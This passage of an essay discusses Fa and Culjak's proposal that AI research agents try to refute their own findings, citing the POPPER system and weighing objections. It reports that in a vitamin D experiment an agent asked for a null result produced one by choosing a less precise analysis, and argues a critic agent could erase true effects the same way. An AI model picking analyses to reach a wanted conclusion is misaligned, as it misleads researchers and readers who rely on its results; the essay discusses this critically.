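Fa and Culjak propose that nobody should treat an agent's result as complete until it includes the best attempt to show that it is wrong. The agent would suggest other explanations, such as errors in measurement or differences between the people compared, and run the checks most likely to overturn its conclusion. Journals would require a package of data and working code, and encourage reviewers to have their own agents attack the main claim. Researchers have always known that they should try to disprove their own results, but under pressure to publish, they seldom found one more check worth the time. Agents make the extra check quick enough that lack of time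 is no longer an excuse for skipping it.

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, as evidence that agents can do this. It runs a series of tests designed to refute a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. By Fa and Culjak's account, it judged hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. But it works only on existing databases and can still accept a false claim about what a gene does.

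Fa and Culjak did not test their own standard. Their vitamin D experiment suggests one difficulty. The agent they asked for a null result got one by choosing a less precise analysis, and a refuting agent could do the same to a true finding. If a real effect faces ten independent tests, each with 80% power, at least one will miss it 89% of the time. Checks that reuse the same data are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but an agent with enough attempts will probably find some defensible analysis in which the effect disappears. Thomas and colleagues make the related objection that researchers can choose which robustness checks to run and report.

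An AI research assistant should record, before it starts, which checks it will run and which failures would count against the claim. It should also report a confidence interval for each check, so that readers can tell a result that contradicts the claim from one too imprecise to confirm it. Using a different company's model as the critic might help, although models trained on much the same text may miss the same errors.

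Even a thorough critic only reanalyses existing data, so Fa and Culjak want scientists to treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They expect that automated laboratories will eventually let agents run these experiments themselves.

Refutation deals with wording more directly than the other remedies, because the critic attacks the claim as written. Given the spun abstract for trial A, a critic could start from the claim that the compound is an effective treatment and quickly find that the primary outcome was not significant. Refutation would be much less useful when a sponsor had chosen the question, because a critic might have found nothing wrong with the tobacco companies' studies of other indoor pollutants.
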